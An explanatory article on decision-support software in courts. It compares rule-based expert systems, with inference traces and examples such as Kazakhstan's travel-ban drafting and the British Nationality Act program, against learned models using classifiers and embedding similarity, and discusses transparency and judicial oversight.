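# Expert systems and neural models in court decision support: transparency, responsibility and human control

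## What does decision support mean in a court, and what are the two kinds of system?

Decision support in a court is software that informs or recommends while a person with legal authority decides. One part of it, document recommendation, suggests documents for a given case file, such as a template, a statute, a similar earlier judgment or a draft order for a judge to sign. Some decision support programs apply rules written by people and can list the rules they applied. Others learn from past files and cannot show their reasoning in the same way.

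In *The Coming of Age of Legal Technology*, van Noortwijk and De Mulder (2022) define decision support by the user's control over the result. A decision support system may do complicated work, but it leaves the choice to the user. A programmed decision-making system takes in the data and decides, even if its users do not understand the computation. Their example of the latter is government software that determines a citizen's tax benefits from address, education, income and employment.

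Courts and their advisers use the term more loosely. The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a Council of Europe body, keeps a public list of court software. Its *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) counts as decision support anything that facilitates or automates a stage of decision-making, from summarising texts to calculating compensation. It adds that nobody has yet reported a fully automated decision without human supervision. France's Court of Cassation seems to use the term more narrowly. According to ActuIA's *AI and Justice*, a trade-press article, the court plans tools for case-law research and assisted writing but rules out "decision-support tools" because the decision belongs to the judge. A drafting aid that CEPEJ counts as decision support would therefore fall outside the French court's use of the term. The wider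 sense is safer to use, since a ready-made draft can steer a judge as much as an explicit recommendation can.

Decision support in that wider sense is the largest group on the list. The Greek Ministry of Justice's *ΕΦΑΡΜΟΓΕΣ ΤΝ ΣΤΑ ΔΙΚΑΣΤΙΚΑ ΣΥΣΤΗΜΑΤΑ ΚΑΤΑΓΕΓΡΑΜΜΕΝΕΣ ΑΠΟ ΤΟ ΚΕΝΤΡΟ ΠΟΡΩΝ ΚΥΒΕΡΝΟΔΙΚΑΙΟΣΥΝΗΣ* (2026), a copy of the list as it stood on 19 February 2026, lists 70 systems under decision support, 43 under triage and workflow, 37 under document search and 4 under the prediction of litigation outcomes. These counts are rough because many tools appear in two categories and some countries report the modules of a single system separately.

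### A debt case from registry to signature

Unpaid debts are among the most routine court matters, and Kazakhstan's courts use software at nearly every step of handling them. The chairman of the country's Supreme Court, Aslambek Mergaliyev, describes these steps in *Digital transformation of the judicial system*, which is therefore an insider's account. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Kazakhstan* (2026), an outside survey from Oxford, lists the same main tools but reports most of their performance figures as claims.

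The creditor files a claim, now almost always electronically. A filter named E-Soty AI checks it for formal defects, such as the wrong court, a missing document or a sum that does not add up. It reportedly checked more than 500,000 claims in the first nine months of 2025 and found errors in 15% of them, some 75,000 claims that might otherwise have been returned to the claimant later. In Spain, according to CEPEJ, the LexNET filing exchange picks out the names in a document and fills in the routing form that users previously had to complete by hand. Council of Europe experts note that software can also assign the case to the right chamber.

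Once the claim reaches a judge, the judge has to find the law. The Kazakh search tool shows how similar each earlier decision is to the text of the claim, as a percentage. The judge can narrow the results by year, type of dispute and region, and open the earlier judgment and its full case file. One click produces a summary of the claim, a list of the plaintiff's arguments and questions the judge might ask each side.

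Suppose the debtor still does not pay, and the court receives a request to bar him from leaving the country. The order does not settle whether he owes the money. According to Mergaliyev, the judge checks only whether the debt exceeds 40 monthly calculation indices (a unit the Kazakh state uses to set fines and thresholds) and whether the debtor had proper advance notice. If both conditions hold, the court grants the ban; otherwise it refuses. A program, which Mergaliyev calls a robot, draws on linked databases and produces a draft within a minute.

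Mergaliyev thinks such an order leaves the judge no evidence to weigh and no case law to apply. This is convincing for the size of the debt, but less so for whether notice was "proper". A database may record that a notice was sent, and the debtor may answer that it went to an address he left years ago. Words like "proper" and "reasonable" are vague in a way that no finite list of conditions settles. Legal theorists call this open texture, and even a rule with two conditions can contain some of it.

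CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) describe a simple kind of drafting, in which software extracts names, dates and amounts from the case papers and puts them into a fixed template. They also propose checks on the text, such as whether the documents are consistent and whether each citation matches an official source. The procedures they list as suited to pilot projects include payment orders, standardised fines and small claims with only documentary evidence.

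The judge then signs the draft. Mergaliyev says that courts handle over a third of their cases and materials with the help of robots, while the Blavatnik School of Government puts the share at up to a quarter of a judge's workload. The two figures measure different things and could both be right. Neither measures how often judges change or refuse the draft, which would be the most useful figure to have.

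### Four outputs that people confuse

Decision support software can produce a document to read, such as an earlier judgment on a similar loan, or a draft to sign. It can also predict an outcome, such as an 80% chance that the creditor wins. In criminal courts, some programs produce a risk score, a number that represents how likely a defendant is to flee or offend again.

People tend to put all four under one heading. In *Decision support system for enforcement of child support obligations*, Zborivskyi, Herts and colleagues list uses of decision support in courts that range from template documents and precedent search to predicting outcomes and the risk of reoffending. Their proposed system for Ukraine combines several of these. One module recommends how to resolve a maintenance dispute, another drafts a decision, and a third uses machine learning to estimate whether the parent will default.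 A Bulgarian tool that CEPEJ classifies as outcome prediction also drafts judicial acts and supplies templates. Silk Way TV's *Judge's digital assistant rollout nears completion in Kazakhstan* describes an assistant that structures claims, reviews case law and predicts outcomes from similar decisions.

The outputs differ in how easily a judge can check them. A judge can read a recommended judgment to see whether it fits the case, and can compare a draft with the case file. A prediction can't be checked this way, because it describes what courts have tended to do and may rest on things that have no bearing on who is right. *Explanation in Hybrid, Two-Stage Models of Legal Prediction* (Branting, 2020) makes this point about programs that predict decisions of the European Court of Human Rights and other tribunals with impressive accuracy. These programs use statistical features of the text,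 such as how often certain word sequences occur, and do not justify the outcome in terms of legally relevant facts. A risk score is even harder to check against the case file, because it concerns what a person will do in future.

The subject here is document recommendation, which means suggesting documents to read and drafts to sign. Predictions and risk scores are still useful as evidence. Experiments with models trained on case texts to predict outcomes show something about what a program learns from a court file, whatever it is then used for. A judge who receives a risk score gets a machine's advice in a real case and is free to follow it or not, much like a judge who receives a suggested draft. The comparison is limited, because a score for a dangerous defendant may well influence a judge in a way that a template for a payment order does not. Outcome prediction is also rare in European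 courts so far. When CEPEJ surveyed its member states in October 2025, none of the 33 that replied mentioned using generative AI to estimate outcomes in figures.

### Rules, learning and mixtures of the two

An expert system is a program that applies rules written by people to the facts of a case. The Kazakh travel ban system is a very small example. It grants the order if the debt exceeds the threshold and the debtor had notice. Larger systems chain many rules together, so that the conclusion of one becomes a condition of the next. Because the program works through explicit rules, it can list the rules and facts it used to reach its conclusion. This list is called an inference trace, and for the travel ban it would be two lines long.

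A learned model is a program whose behaviour its developers have fitted to past examples. The developers collect thousands of old files, each with the template that the clerk chose, and adjust the program until its suggestions mostly match the clerks' choices. Nobody writes rules for when a file calls for a default judgment and when it calls for a hearing, and the model picks up the clerks' habits, good and bad, from the examples. The main kind of learned model is the neural model, which consists of very many adjustable numbers. Many neural models compare texts using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, with similar numbers for similar texts.

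A large language model (LLM) is a neural model, trained on large amounts of text, that can read and write documents. Given the claim and the defence in a debt case, it can summarise both and write an order in passable legal prose. It can also cite a judgment that does not exist. This is usually called hallucination, meaning output that is presented as fact but has no support in the source text or in reliable knowledge. CEPEJ's guidelines treat hallucination as a fault that developers can reduce but not eliminate.

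A hybrid system combines written rules with a learned model. Branting gives the example of benefits for American veterans. The law requires four things: military service, an injury connected with that service, a present disability, and a causal link between the injury and the disability. The requirement that a claimant meet all four can be written as a rule. A model that interprets text can then help determine whether medical letters establish the causal link.

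John Horty of the University of Pittsburgh built a retrieval system for statutes as early as 1960, as van Noortwijk and De Mulder recount; users submitted questions and got the answers much later, sometimes the next morning. Researchers built many of the first legal expert systems in the 1970s and 1980s. One of the best known came from Imperial College London, where a group around Marek Sergot and Robert Kowalski rewrote the British Nationality Act as a logic program and published the result in 1986. Van Noortwijk and De Mulder built JURICAS in the same decade, a system that asked the user questions and gave preprogrammed answers. Early hybrid systems gave impressively good explanations, in Branting's judgment, but someone had to enter the facts of each case by hand, which kept the systems small. In 1999 Stranieri, Zeleznikow and colleagues combined rules with neural networks for Australian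 family law. Models that work directly from the text of a case removed the manual data entry but lost much of the explanation. LLMs are the most recent development. Of the 51 tools that CEPEJ added to its list in 2025, 33 fall under decision support, a majority that CEPEJ connects with the use of LLMs for legal research and drafting.

### Three meanings of transparency

"Transparent" can describe the program, one of its outputs or the court, and people arguing about court software often shift between these meanings. A program is transparent if an outsider can inspect its workings. An output is transparent if the user is told why the case file led to that recommendation. A court is transparent if the judge's written decision gives reasons to the parties and to a court of appeal.

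The travel ban shows fairly clearly how inspecting a program, explaining one of its outputs and giving reasons for an order differ. A lawyer could inspect the program by reading its two conditions. The explanation of one output would give this debtor's balance and the date of his notice. The order itself has to include the reasons why he may not leave the country, written for him.

The first meaning is much less useful for a neural model. Even if the owner published every number inside it, a judge would not understand it any better. Branting argues that inspecting a program generally helps only where its steps rest on concepts that have legal meaning or connect with the facts of the case, and a network's internal weights do neither. He is also wary of methods that construct an explanation afterward, since these can mislead the user about the actual basis of a prediction. An explanation can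 be plausible, meaning that it convinces a reader, without being faithful, meaning that it states what actually produced the output.

CEPEJ conflates the first two meanings. In one paragraph of its guidelines, it asks both for an understandable account of how the system reached each result and for models that reveal their internal decision-making. A tool that links every sentence of a summary to a page of the file would partly meet the first demand. No LLM now in use plainly meets the second, which is awkward because the guidelines are meant to tell courts how to use LLMs.

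The court's reasons are separate from anything either kind of system produces. Branting notes that adjudicators have to justify each decision whether or not a tool helped them. The law also requires the court to state its reasons so that the parties can understand the decision and appeal. Even a perfect inference trace does not fulfil this duty. A judge who finds a precedent with an opaque search engine can still fulfil it by reading the precedent and explaining in her own words why it applies.

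### The person at the end of the chain

The effect of a recommendation then depends on what the judge does with it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without adequate checking. CEPEJ's guidelines warn against it and describe a related "bubble effect", in which a judge who is impressed by the tool stops consulting the original case-law databases and the underlying documents. An override is a user's decision that departs from the tool's recommendation. Under the guidelines, judges need not specially justify an override, because having to defend each one would itself pressure them to conform. A human in the loop is an arrangement in which no output takes effect until a person has reviewed it.

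That last definition depends on what counts as "reviewed". In the case of the debtor whose notice went to his old address, the database shows a notice, so the program drafts the travel ban. One judge opens the file, sees the returned envelope and refuses the order, which is an override. Another judge, who has signed two hundred such drafts without finding a mistake, signs this one without opening the file. The signature looks the same as on a properly reviewed order, and the draft would appear in court statistics as accepted.

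## How does an expert system reach a recommendation and show its reasoning?

An expert system has three parts. Its rule base holds rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then this follows". Its facts describe one case, such as the size of a debt or the date of a notice. Its inference engine is the program that matches facts to rules and draws conclusions. The engine contains no law, so the same engine can apply rules on travel bans or rules on citizenship. When a statute changes, people rewrite only the rules.

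The Kazakh program that drafts travel bans for debtors is small enough to write out. Rule 2 below is the test that Mergaliyev describes, with the debt counted in monthly calculation indices. He does not explain how the program checks that notice was proper, so Rule 1 is a guess at what such a program could look up.

- Rule 1: If the database records a notice sent to the debtor before the request for a ban, then the debtor had proper notice.
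- Rule 2: If the debt exceeds 40 indices and the debtor had proper notice, then draft an order granting the ban. Otherwise draft a refusal.

### Running the rules on a file

Suppose a file contains a debt of 55 indices, a notice sent on 3 March and a request for a ban dated 2 April. An inference engine can reason forward from these facts to a recommendation, or backward from a possible recommendation to the facts that would support it.

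Forward chaining starts from the facts. The engine searches the rules for one whose conditions the facts satisfy. Rule 1 qualifies, so the engine adds "the debtor had proper notice" to the facts and searches the rules again. The facts now satisfy Rule 2, so the engine adds "grant the ban". On the next pass, no rule adds anything new, and the engine stops.

Backward chaining starts from the question. The engine looks for a rule that could end in "grant the ban", finds Rule 2 and turns its two conditions into smaller questions. The file answers the one about the debt. It does not directly answer the one about notice, so the engine looks for a rule that could, finds Rule 1 and compares the dates. Either way the draft is the same, and so is the inference trace:

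```
File A
  Facts:   debt 55 indices; notice sent 3 March; ban requested 2 April
  Rule 1:  3 March is before 2 April, so the debtor had proper notice
  Rule 2:  55 exceeds 40 and the debtor had proper notice, so GRANT
```

In the next file the debt is larger, but the database has no notice.

```
File B
  Facts:   debt 62 indices; no notice on record; ban requested 2 April
  Rule 1:  no notice on record, so proper notice not shown
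  Rule 2:  62 exceeds 40 but proper notice not shown, so REFUSE
```

In File B the program treats a missing record as a missing notice. Logic programmers call this negation as failure, which means the program treats whatever it cannot show to be true as false. This is reasonable if the database is complete, but if an official handed the debtor a notice and forgot to record it, the creditor gets a refusal he does not deserve.

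The direction of chaining can also affect what the trace contains. With a debt of 31 indices, a backward-chaining engine can stop after checking the debt, leaving notice out of the trace. If the creditor returns once interest has raised the debt to 41, his request may fail again because of a problem with notice that he could have learned about the first time.

Most legal rules also have exceptions. Mergaliyev mentions none for the travel ban, so this one is invented:

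- Rule 3 (invented): If a clinic confirms that the debtor needs urgent treatment abroad, then an exception to Rule 2 applies.

Rule 2 now needs the words "unless an exception applies". Logicians call such a rule defeasible, because its conclusion stands only until something defeats it. If the debtor in File A produces a letter from a clinic, the trace changes:

```
File A, with the clinic's letter
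  Facts:   as before, plus urgent treatment abroad confirmed
  Rule 1:  3 March is before 2 April, so the debtor had proper notice
  Rule 3:  urgent treatment confirmed, so an exception applies (invented)
  Rule 2:  both conditions hold but an exception applies, so REFUSE
```

Adding a fact has removed a conclusion. This cannot happen in ordinary mathematical proof, where a theorem still follows when premises are added. The exception also puts the burden of proof on the debtor, because the program assumes that no urgent treatment is needed unless the file contains a letter. Whoever wrote the rule chose this, perhaps without thinking of it as a legal choice.

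### The British Nationality Act as a program

In the early 1980s, it was an open question whether this method could handle a real statute. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) tested it in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* by translating a large part of the 1981 Act into rules for Prolog, a programming language in which programs consist of logical statements. Under the Act's opening clause, a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect is a citizen if their father or mother is a citizen or is settled there. In the translation, which stays close to that wording, person x is a citizen if x was born in the UK on date y, y is on or after the date the Act took effect, and x has a parent who qualified on date y.

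The program chains backward and prompts the user for facts as it needs them. In the printed example, the user wants to know whether a boy named Peter was a citizen on 16 January 1984. The program prompts for his date and place of birth, then for his father's name. A user who doesn't see why the father is relevant can type "why", and the screen shows the rules the program is testing, from the father's status up to Peter's citizenship. Once the answer appears, the user can type "how" to see the rule that produced it and that rule's conditions, then open any condition to see the rule beneath.

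Sergot and colleagues chose the Act because it suited the method. Citizenship under it depends mostly on concrete matters such as when and where someone was born. The Act was also fairly self-contained, and no court had yet interpreted it when they began in the summer of 1983. Vague phrases such as "good character" and "reasonable excuse" occur only at the lowest level of detail. The program treats them as satisfied and qualifies its answer, concluding, for example, that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. This makes the assumption visible but leaves open whether Peter meets the condition. Sergot and colleagues state explicitly that they did not try to simulate legal reasoning in general.

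Sergot and colleagues had to rewrite their rules repeatedly, even though this statute suited the method. The first version concluded only that someone was a citizen. A later subsection depended on which provision had made the person a citizen, so the rules had to record that too. Another section lets children become legitimate when their parents marry, and a man counts as the father only of his legitimate children. "Parent of" therefore became "parent of on a given date", and every rule that mentioned parents had to change. Sergot and colleagues accept that this is trial and error. Nobody can prove that the rules match the Act in the way a programmer can prove that a program matches its specification.

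Under the Act, a newborn found abandoned in the UK counts as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Sergot and colleagues consider what happens if the rules handle the contrary by negation as failure. Because nobody knows who the parents are, the program cannot show that either of them qualifies, so it concludes that neither does. It treats this as showing the contrary and concludes that the baby is not a citizen, which is the opposite of what the Act intends.

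A trace of that reasoning would be faithful, but the result would still be wrong in law. The same can happen with Rule 1. If Kazakh law requires the notice to reach the debtor, a rule that checks only whether someone sent it is wrong, and the trace for File A will still reproduce that rule faithfully. A readable trace gives a judge a chance to spot the mistake, but only if she reads it and already knows the law on notice.

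Sergot and colleagues got around the problem by having the program prompt the user to answer the negative question directly, once it had established that the baby was found abandoned and both parents had been identified. They call this not entirely satisfactory. The exercise also showed that the Act has no provision for withdrawing the earlier conclusion, as it should be, if the parents turn up later and neither qualifies. Finding such gaps before a law takes effect may be a better use for the method than deciding cases. When the group demonstrated the program to the Home Office in January 1984, officials who had worked on the Act also saw its potential for drafting.

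### What the critics said

COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)* criticises the program for treating the Act as if it stood alone. The coded rules leave out other legislation that can affect how the Act applies, as well as the courts' continuing interpretation of it. It also objects to leaving vague terms to the user. Only a court or tribunal can decide with authority what "good character" means, and a user who guesses differently gets an answer with no legal standing. Sergot and colleagues had already conceded most of these points. The criticism applies more strongly to anyone who builds a working system for courts on the same pattern and overlooks these limits.

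Philip Leith wrote his doctoral thesis on legal expert systems in the 1980s, then turned against them and published an attack on logic programming that the journal printing it disowned. In *The rise and fall of the legal expert system*, Leith (2010) argues that the problem was researchers' view of law rather than the software. They assumed that law was a core of rules and that anyone who knew the rules could give advice. Lawyers encouraged them because law schools then taught a similar view, which Leith traces to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In Leith's view, legislation gets its meaning from how people interpret it in a social setting, and translating it into "if" and "then" rules leaves that interpretation out. He adds that the systems went unused and that most were little more than checklists.

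Leith admits that he is settling old scores, but he is probably right about the ambitions of the 1980s, since Prolog programs did not replace lawyers. His remark about boxes to tick also fits the Kazakh program, which courts do use. The program has two boxes, and it saves work because databases fill them in. Mergaliyev says that courts use a similar algorithm for alimony orders, and that a provision added to the Code of Civil Procedure now allows the information system to prepare draft court documents. The rule-based method seems to have survived because it was narrowed to smaller tasks, which would not have interested the researchers of the 1980s.

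### Conflicting rules and missing facts

File B raised the question of what a program should do when a fact is missing. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework, built by researchers in Toulouse, that addresses both missing facts and contradictory rules. It is designed to check whether police and other law enforcement agencies may process or share personal data under European Union law. It doesn't decide court cases, although the reasoning would be similar if it did.

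For each article of law, the researchers write one rule that tests whether the article applies and another that tests whether the situation meets its conditions. Their main example is Article 10 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive, which covers sensitive data such as health records or political opinions. Police may process these data only where it is strictly necessary, with proper safeguards, and on one of three grounds: legislation authorises the processing, the processing protects someone's vital interests, or the person has made the data public. The word "only" implies that processing is otherwise forbidden, so the researchers add a default rule that forbids it and a priority rule that lets the permission override the prohibition when both apply.

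The engine first applies all the ordinary rules and then deletes the conclusions that a priority rule overrides. If the remaining conclusions are compatible, it classifies the action as permitted, forbidden, obligatory or optional. An obligation combined with a permission gives an obligation, but a permission combined with a prohibition is a contradiction. When there is a contradiction, the framework shows the user which rules conflict and prompts them to choose which should prevail. It keeps the answer as a temporary rule until an expert validates it. Bouche-Pillon and colleagues expect contradictions to come mainly from badly encoded rules or forgotten exceptions. That may be true for data protection, but in court the whole dispute is sometimes about which of two rules prevails, and a clerk should not settle that by answering a prompt, even temporarily.

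If an article applies but the situation satisfies no rule, the framework looks for the missing facts. It turns each applicable rule into a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions, one for each condition. For Article 10, the tree first checks whether the data are sensitive, then whether the processing is necessary, whether safeguards exist, and whether any of the three grounds is present. The engine follows the tree until it reaches a question that the known facts don't answer, which shows what to ask the user.

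A simple version of the search stops at the first unmet condition. The user supplies that fact, runs the program again and finds that another is missing, much like the creditor with the debt of 31 indices. This version also ranks rules by how far down the tree the engine got, which can make a rule with one unmet condition near the top seem further from being satisfied than a rule with three at the bottom. The improved version removes the unmet condition and any later conditions that depend on it, rebuilds the tree and continues until all the remaining conditions are satisfied. It can then ask for all the missing facts at once.

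Default rules can prevent this search from starting. In the published algorithm, the search starts only when the situation satisfies no rule, but a default prohibition is satisfied as soon as the data are sensitive. So if nobody has entered whether the processing is necessary, the framework seems bound to return "forbidden" as a decided result instead of asking. Anyone who writes rules for travel bans must also choose whether missing information leads to a default result or a question. Under "refuse unless notice is shown", File B ends in a refusal, whereas a program that treats the missing date as a gap would send the clerk to look for the notice.

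With a decided result, the user also gets the statutes and regulations behind the rules that led to it. Bouche-Pillon and colleagues leave out case law because, unlike a statute, a line of judgments usually has no single authoritative text. This may be enough for a police data officer, but a judge needs to know how higher courts have interpreted "strictly necessary", which a link to Article 10 does not show. The framework is also at an early stage. The researchers extract the rules by hand and describe their tests so far as proofs of concept.

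### Criminal law in rules

*XAI-LAW* (Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a judge's work. The group at the University of Udine has encoded articles of the Italian Criminal Code, including those on theft, robbery, assault and personal injury, and intends the tool to support legal experts during a trial. One rule classifies a theft as "theft by snatching" if the thief used force on the object and not on the person. If there was violence toward the person, the crime becomes robbery.

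The vague question between the two is how closely the object clung to the victim's body. The rules leave this open by listing several levels of closeness, and the engine works out a separate outcome for each. If a photograph shows a gap between the handbag and the victim's waist, the user can enter that as a constraint to remove the outcomes it rules out. Dovier and colleagues suggest that a judge might rely on a conclusion that holds in every outcome and examine more carefully one that holds in only a few.

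The encoders also found rulings that contradict each other. Italy's Court of Cassation classed neck pain as an illness in 2008, but a Bari court held in 2022 that it is only pain. Whether an attacker caused "personal injuries" can depend on which ruling applies. The later ruling prevails under one principle of interpretation, and the higher court's ruling prevails under another. The program reports the contradiction and leaves it to the user, which is the right way to handle a question of law that judges have not settled.

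The explanation appears as an indented tree of sentences. In one example, the conclusion is that Carlo injured Beatrice, because he caused her a skin lesion and had general intent to harm her. The tree is easy to read, but someone typed in Carlo's intent as a fact, and his lawyer would presumably dispute it at length. The sentence at the top begins "It is evident that", but those words come from a template attached to the rule and would appear however weak the evidence of intent was.

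Dovier and colleagues mostly tested the encoding and its speed. They checked the rules against past verdicts from two legal databases and loosened or tightened them until the program gave the expected results. Across 30 test cases, the program took an average of 0.078 seconds to produce a written explanation and 1.65 seconds to produce a diagram. The researchers also had a program propose new rules from past judgments, using about 22 judgments for most groups of articles and 70 for the largest. One rule it learned was that a person who slaps another causes damage. These runs took between 0.2 seconds and about nine minutes. In the fastest runs, the program chose from lists of 11 or 21 candidate rules that the researchers had written, so it did rather little of the legal work. None of these figures measures how often the tool agrees with verdicts it was not adjusted to fit, or whether a judge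 understands its explanations correctly.

### Choices that the trace does not show

Open texture limits all of these systems, regardless of computing power. A programmer can write down everything a statute contains about "proper notice" and still not know whether a text message counts. According to Arias, Moreno-Rebato and colleagues (2023), an expert usually picks one interpretation and the programmer encodes it. The interpretation then looks like any other rule. The trace for File A contains the words "so the debtor had proper notice", but no indication that "proper" could have been interpreted differently.

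The choice can be a single number. Dovier and colleagues encode a robbery in which the attacker held a woman's head still while taking her earrings. They enter the closeness of the earrings to her body as level 4 because earrings are fastened to the earlobe. This is a sensible interpretation, but it is entered as a fact. They also tried having ChatGPT encode the concept, and it produced a rule about whether the thief had control of the object, which does not capture the concept.

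Arias and colleagues propose showing the user the alternatives. Their system, s(LAW), covers the allocation of places at publicly funded schools. Children get points for living near the school. The regulations measure nearness by district except in cases of "force majeure", meaning abnormal events outside anyone's control, but do not define in advance which events qualify. Each school can also award a few points as it sees fit. The system applies the fixed criteria. For the rest, it gives the school the lawful options to choose from, each with a justification in plain language.

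A travel ban program built this way would give the judge two drafts for the debtor whose envelope came back. One would grant the ban on the reading that sending a notice is enough, and the other would refuse it on the reading that the notice has to arrive. The judge would then decide the legal question, as a judge should. This works for one or two vague terms, but three terms with three readings each would produce 27 drafts, which a judge in a busy registry will not compare.

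The two groups disagree about whose explanations are more trustworthy. Arias and colleagues build theirs by working backward from the question, a method called backward chaining. They consider explanations from systems that compute every conclusion at once to be incomplete, or too slow on large problems. Dovier and colleagues, who use a system of that kind, reply that backward chaining can produce an answer even when the rules as a whole contradict each other. This is a danger for a court because a backward-chaining engine explores only the rules relevant to the question, so its trace can look flawless even if there is a contradiction elsewhere in the rule base.

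Wrong facts are probably a more common danger. The engine accepts whatever the clerk or the database supplies, and the trace repeats it. The trace does help here, because it shows the false premise to the debtor, who can dispute it. Kazakhstan also reduces the risk by choosing which cases to automate. Since August 2024, Mergaliyev reports, its courts have automated the review of administrative offences in which nobody contests the evidence, such as traffic accidents where the parties need a ruling only for an insurance claim. The system turns the official's electronic report into a draft ruling for the judge to sign. A case would still be treated as uncontested if the driver didn't realise that he could contest the report.

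### Traces that people can read

A trace of two rules is short, but the printed extract of Peter's case runs to more than a dozen questions, even though Sergot and colleagues left out the complications of illegitimate and posthumous children to keep it readable. A full trace for a hard case under a long statute could run to pages, and a judge may prefer to trust a draft than read that much to check it. Letting the user open one step at a time, as the "how" command did in 1986, still works well for someone who knows which step to open, but a taxpayer or a debtor usually doesn't know.

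Zuurmond, Borg and colleagues (2023), in *Human-centred explanation of rule-based decision-making systems in the legal domain*, start from the questions people ask. Most of the researchers work at the Dutch Tax and Customs Administration, whose program for calculating interest on late tax is their test case. They distinguish the experts who write and check the rules from the support staff who must explain decisions to taxpayers. The experts can ask, for instance, whether the program can produce every output from the inputs it receives. This check reveals missing links between rules, but not misreadings of the tax code.

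When a taxpayer wants to know why he owes interest, the staff member asks the tool. She gets a diagram and a short text with the rule that applied, a link to the statute, the conditions that were met and the relevant dates. She can ask separately for the full trace and for the personal data behind the decision. She then explains the result in her own words. This seems sound for a court registry too, since lay people don't have to read the trace but it remains available. Zuurmond and colleagues show that the tool can generate such answers, but they did not measure whether taxpayers understood them.

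The tool also cannot answer "why not" or "what if", the questions a losing party is most likely to ask. The creditor in File B wants to know why he did not get his ban and whether a notice sent tomorrow would change the result. The tool stores how rules and facts relate but cannot recalculate a decision. The rule-based method does allow recalculation, since an engine can run File B again with a notice date filled in and compare the two traces. The Toulouse decision trees already partly answer "why not", because they list every condition a file has failed to meet.

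## How does a learned model pick a document to recommend?

A learned model compares the new file with old ones and suggests a document that courts used in similar files. Unlike the program for travel bans, it has no rule about notice. Courts and researchers mostly use three methods. A classifier assigns the file to one of a fixed set of templates. An embedding search ranks documents by how similar their text is to the file's. An LLM with retrieval finds documents and then writes a draft from them.

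### Sorting files into known templates

A classifier needs a fixed list of templates and a set of old files for which clerks have already chosen a template. For example, a registry might have three templates for unpaid debts: a default judgment for debtors who never replied, a payment order and a notice of hearing. The program turns each file into numbers, for instance by counting how often each word occurs. It holds one weight per word for each template. To score a template for a file, it multiplies each word's count by that template's weight for the word and adds up the results.

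At first the weights are arbitrary, so the scores are useless. During training, the program goes through the old files and adjusts the weights slightly for each one, so that the template the clerk chose scores higher and the others score lower. A neural classifier learns in the same way, but it has several layers of weights and can respond to combinations of words.

A formula called softmax turns the scores into percentages. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. If the templates for a default judgment, a payment order and a hearing score 2, 1 and 0, the powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The templates then get 67%, 24% and 9%.

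At best, "default judgment, 67%" means that clerks chose that template in about two thirds of similar files, and only if the developers have checked the percentages against real frequencies. A clerk could easily misread it as the chance that a default judgment is legally correct. The percentages add up to 100 whatever the file contains. If the debtor has gone bankrupt and none of the three templates fits, one of them still comes first, unless the developers have added a "none of these" option. If the court adopts a fourth template, the classifier cannot suggest it until clerks have used it often enough to supply examples and someone has retrained the program.

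### Ranking documents by similarity

With an embedding search, new templates can be added without retraining the model. The program computes and stores an embedding (a list of numbers) for every template or earlier judgment. When a new file arrives, the program computes the file's embedding and lists the documents with the closest embeddings first. To add a template, the program only needs to compute and store one more embedding.

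The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. Each embedding is treated as an arrow, and the measure is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

```
cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)
```

The top half, a · b, multiplies each number in a by the number in the same position in b and adds up the products. The bottom half multiplies the lengths of the two arrows, where each length is the square root of the sum of the arrow's squared numbers. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at a right angle score 0. Mentzingen, António and colleagues (2024), in *Textual similarity for legal precedents discovery*, explain why the angle works better than the plain distance: two similar documents can lie far apart merely because one is longer, while their arrows still point in much the same direction.

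Real embeddings often have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose a request for a travel ban has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). Its length is the square root of 0.64 + 0.36, which is 1. The three templates below also have length 1, so the formula's denominator is always 1 and the result equals the numerator.

| Template | Embedding | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
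| A: refuse the ban | (1, 0) | 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 | 0.80 |
| B: grant the ban | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.96 |
| C: lift an earlier ban | (0, 1) | 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 | 0.60 |

The clerk sees B first, then A, then C. B's score of 0.96 does not mean that B has a 96% chance of being right. The search tool in Kazakhstan's courts shows judges the similarity as a percentage, which makes it easy to misread as a probability.

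### Nearly the same words, opposite result

Suppose the file at (0.8, 0.6) is File A, where the creditor sent notice on 3 March. File B comes from the same creditor on the same standard form, except that the notice line is blank. One line in several pages barely moves the embedding, perhaps to (0.78, 0.63). The scores are now 0.78 for refusing, 0.97 for granting and 0.63 for lifting an earlier ban. The search again puts "grant the ban" first, with a slightly higher score than before, although the judge has to refuse because the notice is missing.

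Silva, Cortes and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Semantic Embeddings and Knowledge Graphs for Identifying Decision Patterns*, compared 388 decisions on payroll loans from the state court of Maranhão in Brazil. Pairs of decisions clustered around a cosine similarity of 0.94, and the researchers warn that text alone may not separate such cases well. The figure may be high partly because some embedding models give high scores to almost any two texts of the same type. A ranking can still work if the small remaining differences reflect legally relevant facts.

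Paragraph embeddings may not capture every detail that matters when recommending a document. In *On the explainability of case law recommendations using paragraph embeddings*, Wenink tested them on Dutch criminal judgments. The embeddings captured a section's role in the judgment but not which punishments the court had imposed. Wenink extracted the punishments with written patterns and rules instead. A court could handle notice the same way, by looking up the date in a database and removing the templates that don't fit before the search starts.

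### Scoring a list of suggestions

Researchers usually score a list of suggested documents on its first k entries, where k is the number a user is likely to look at. Precision is the share of those k documents that are relevant. Recall is the share of all relevant documents in the collection that appear among the k.

If the collection holds four earlier judgments that bear on the debtor's case, and the tool's first five suggestions include three of them, precision is 3 out of 5, or 60%, and recall is 3 out of 4, or 75%. If the clerk extends the list to ten and it then includes the fourth judgment, recall rises to 100% and precision falls to 40%. Precision probably matters more when the tool is finding a template to save typing, while a judge who must not overlook a binding precedent needs high recall.

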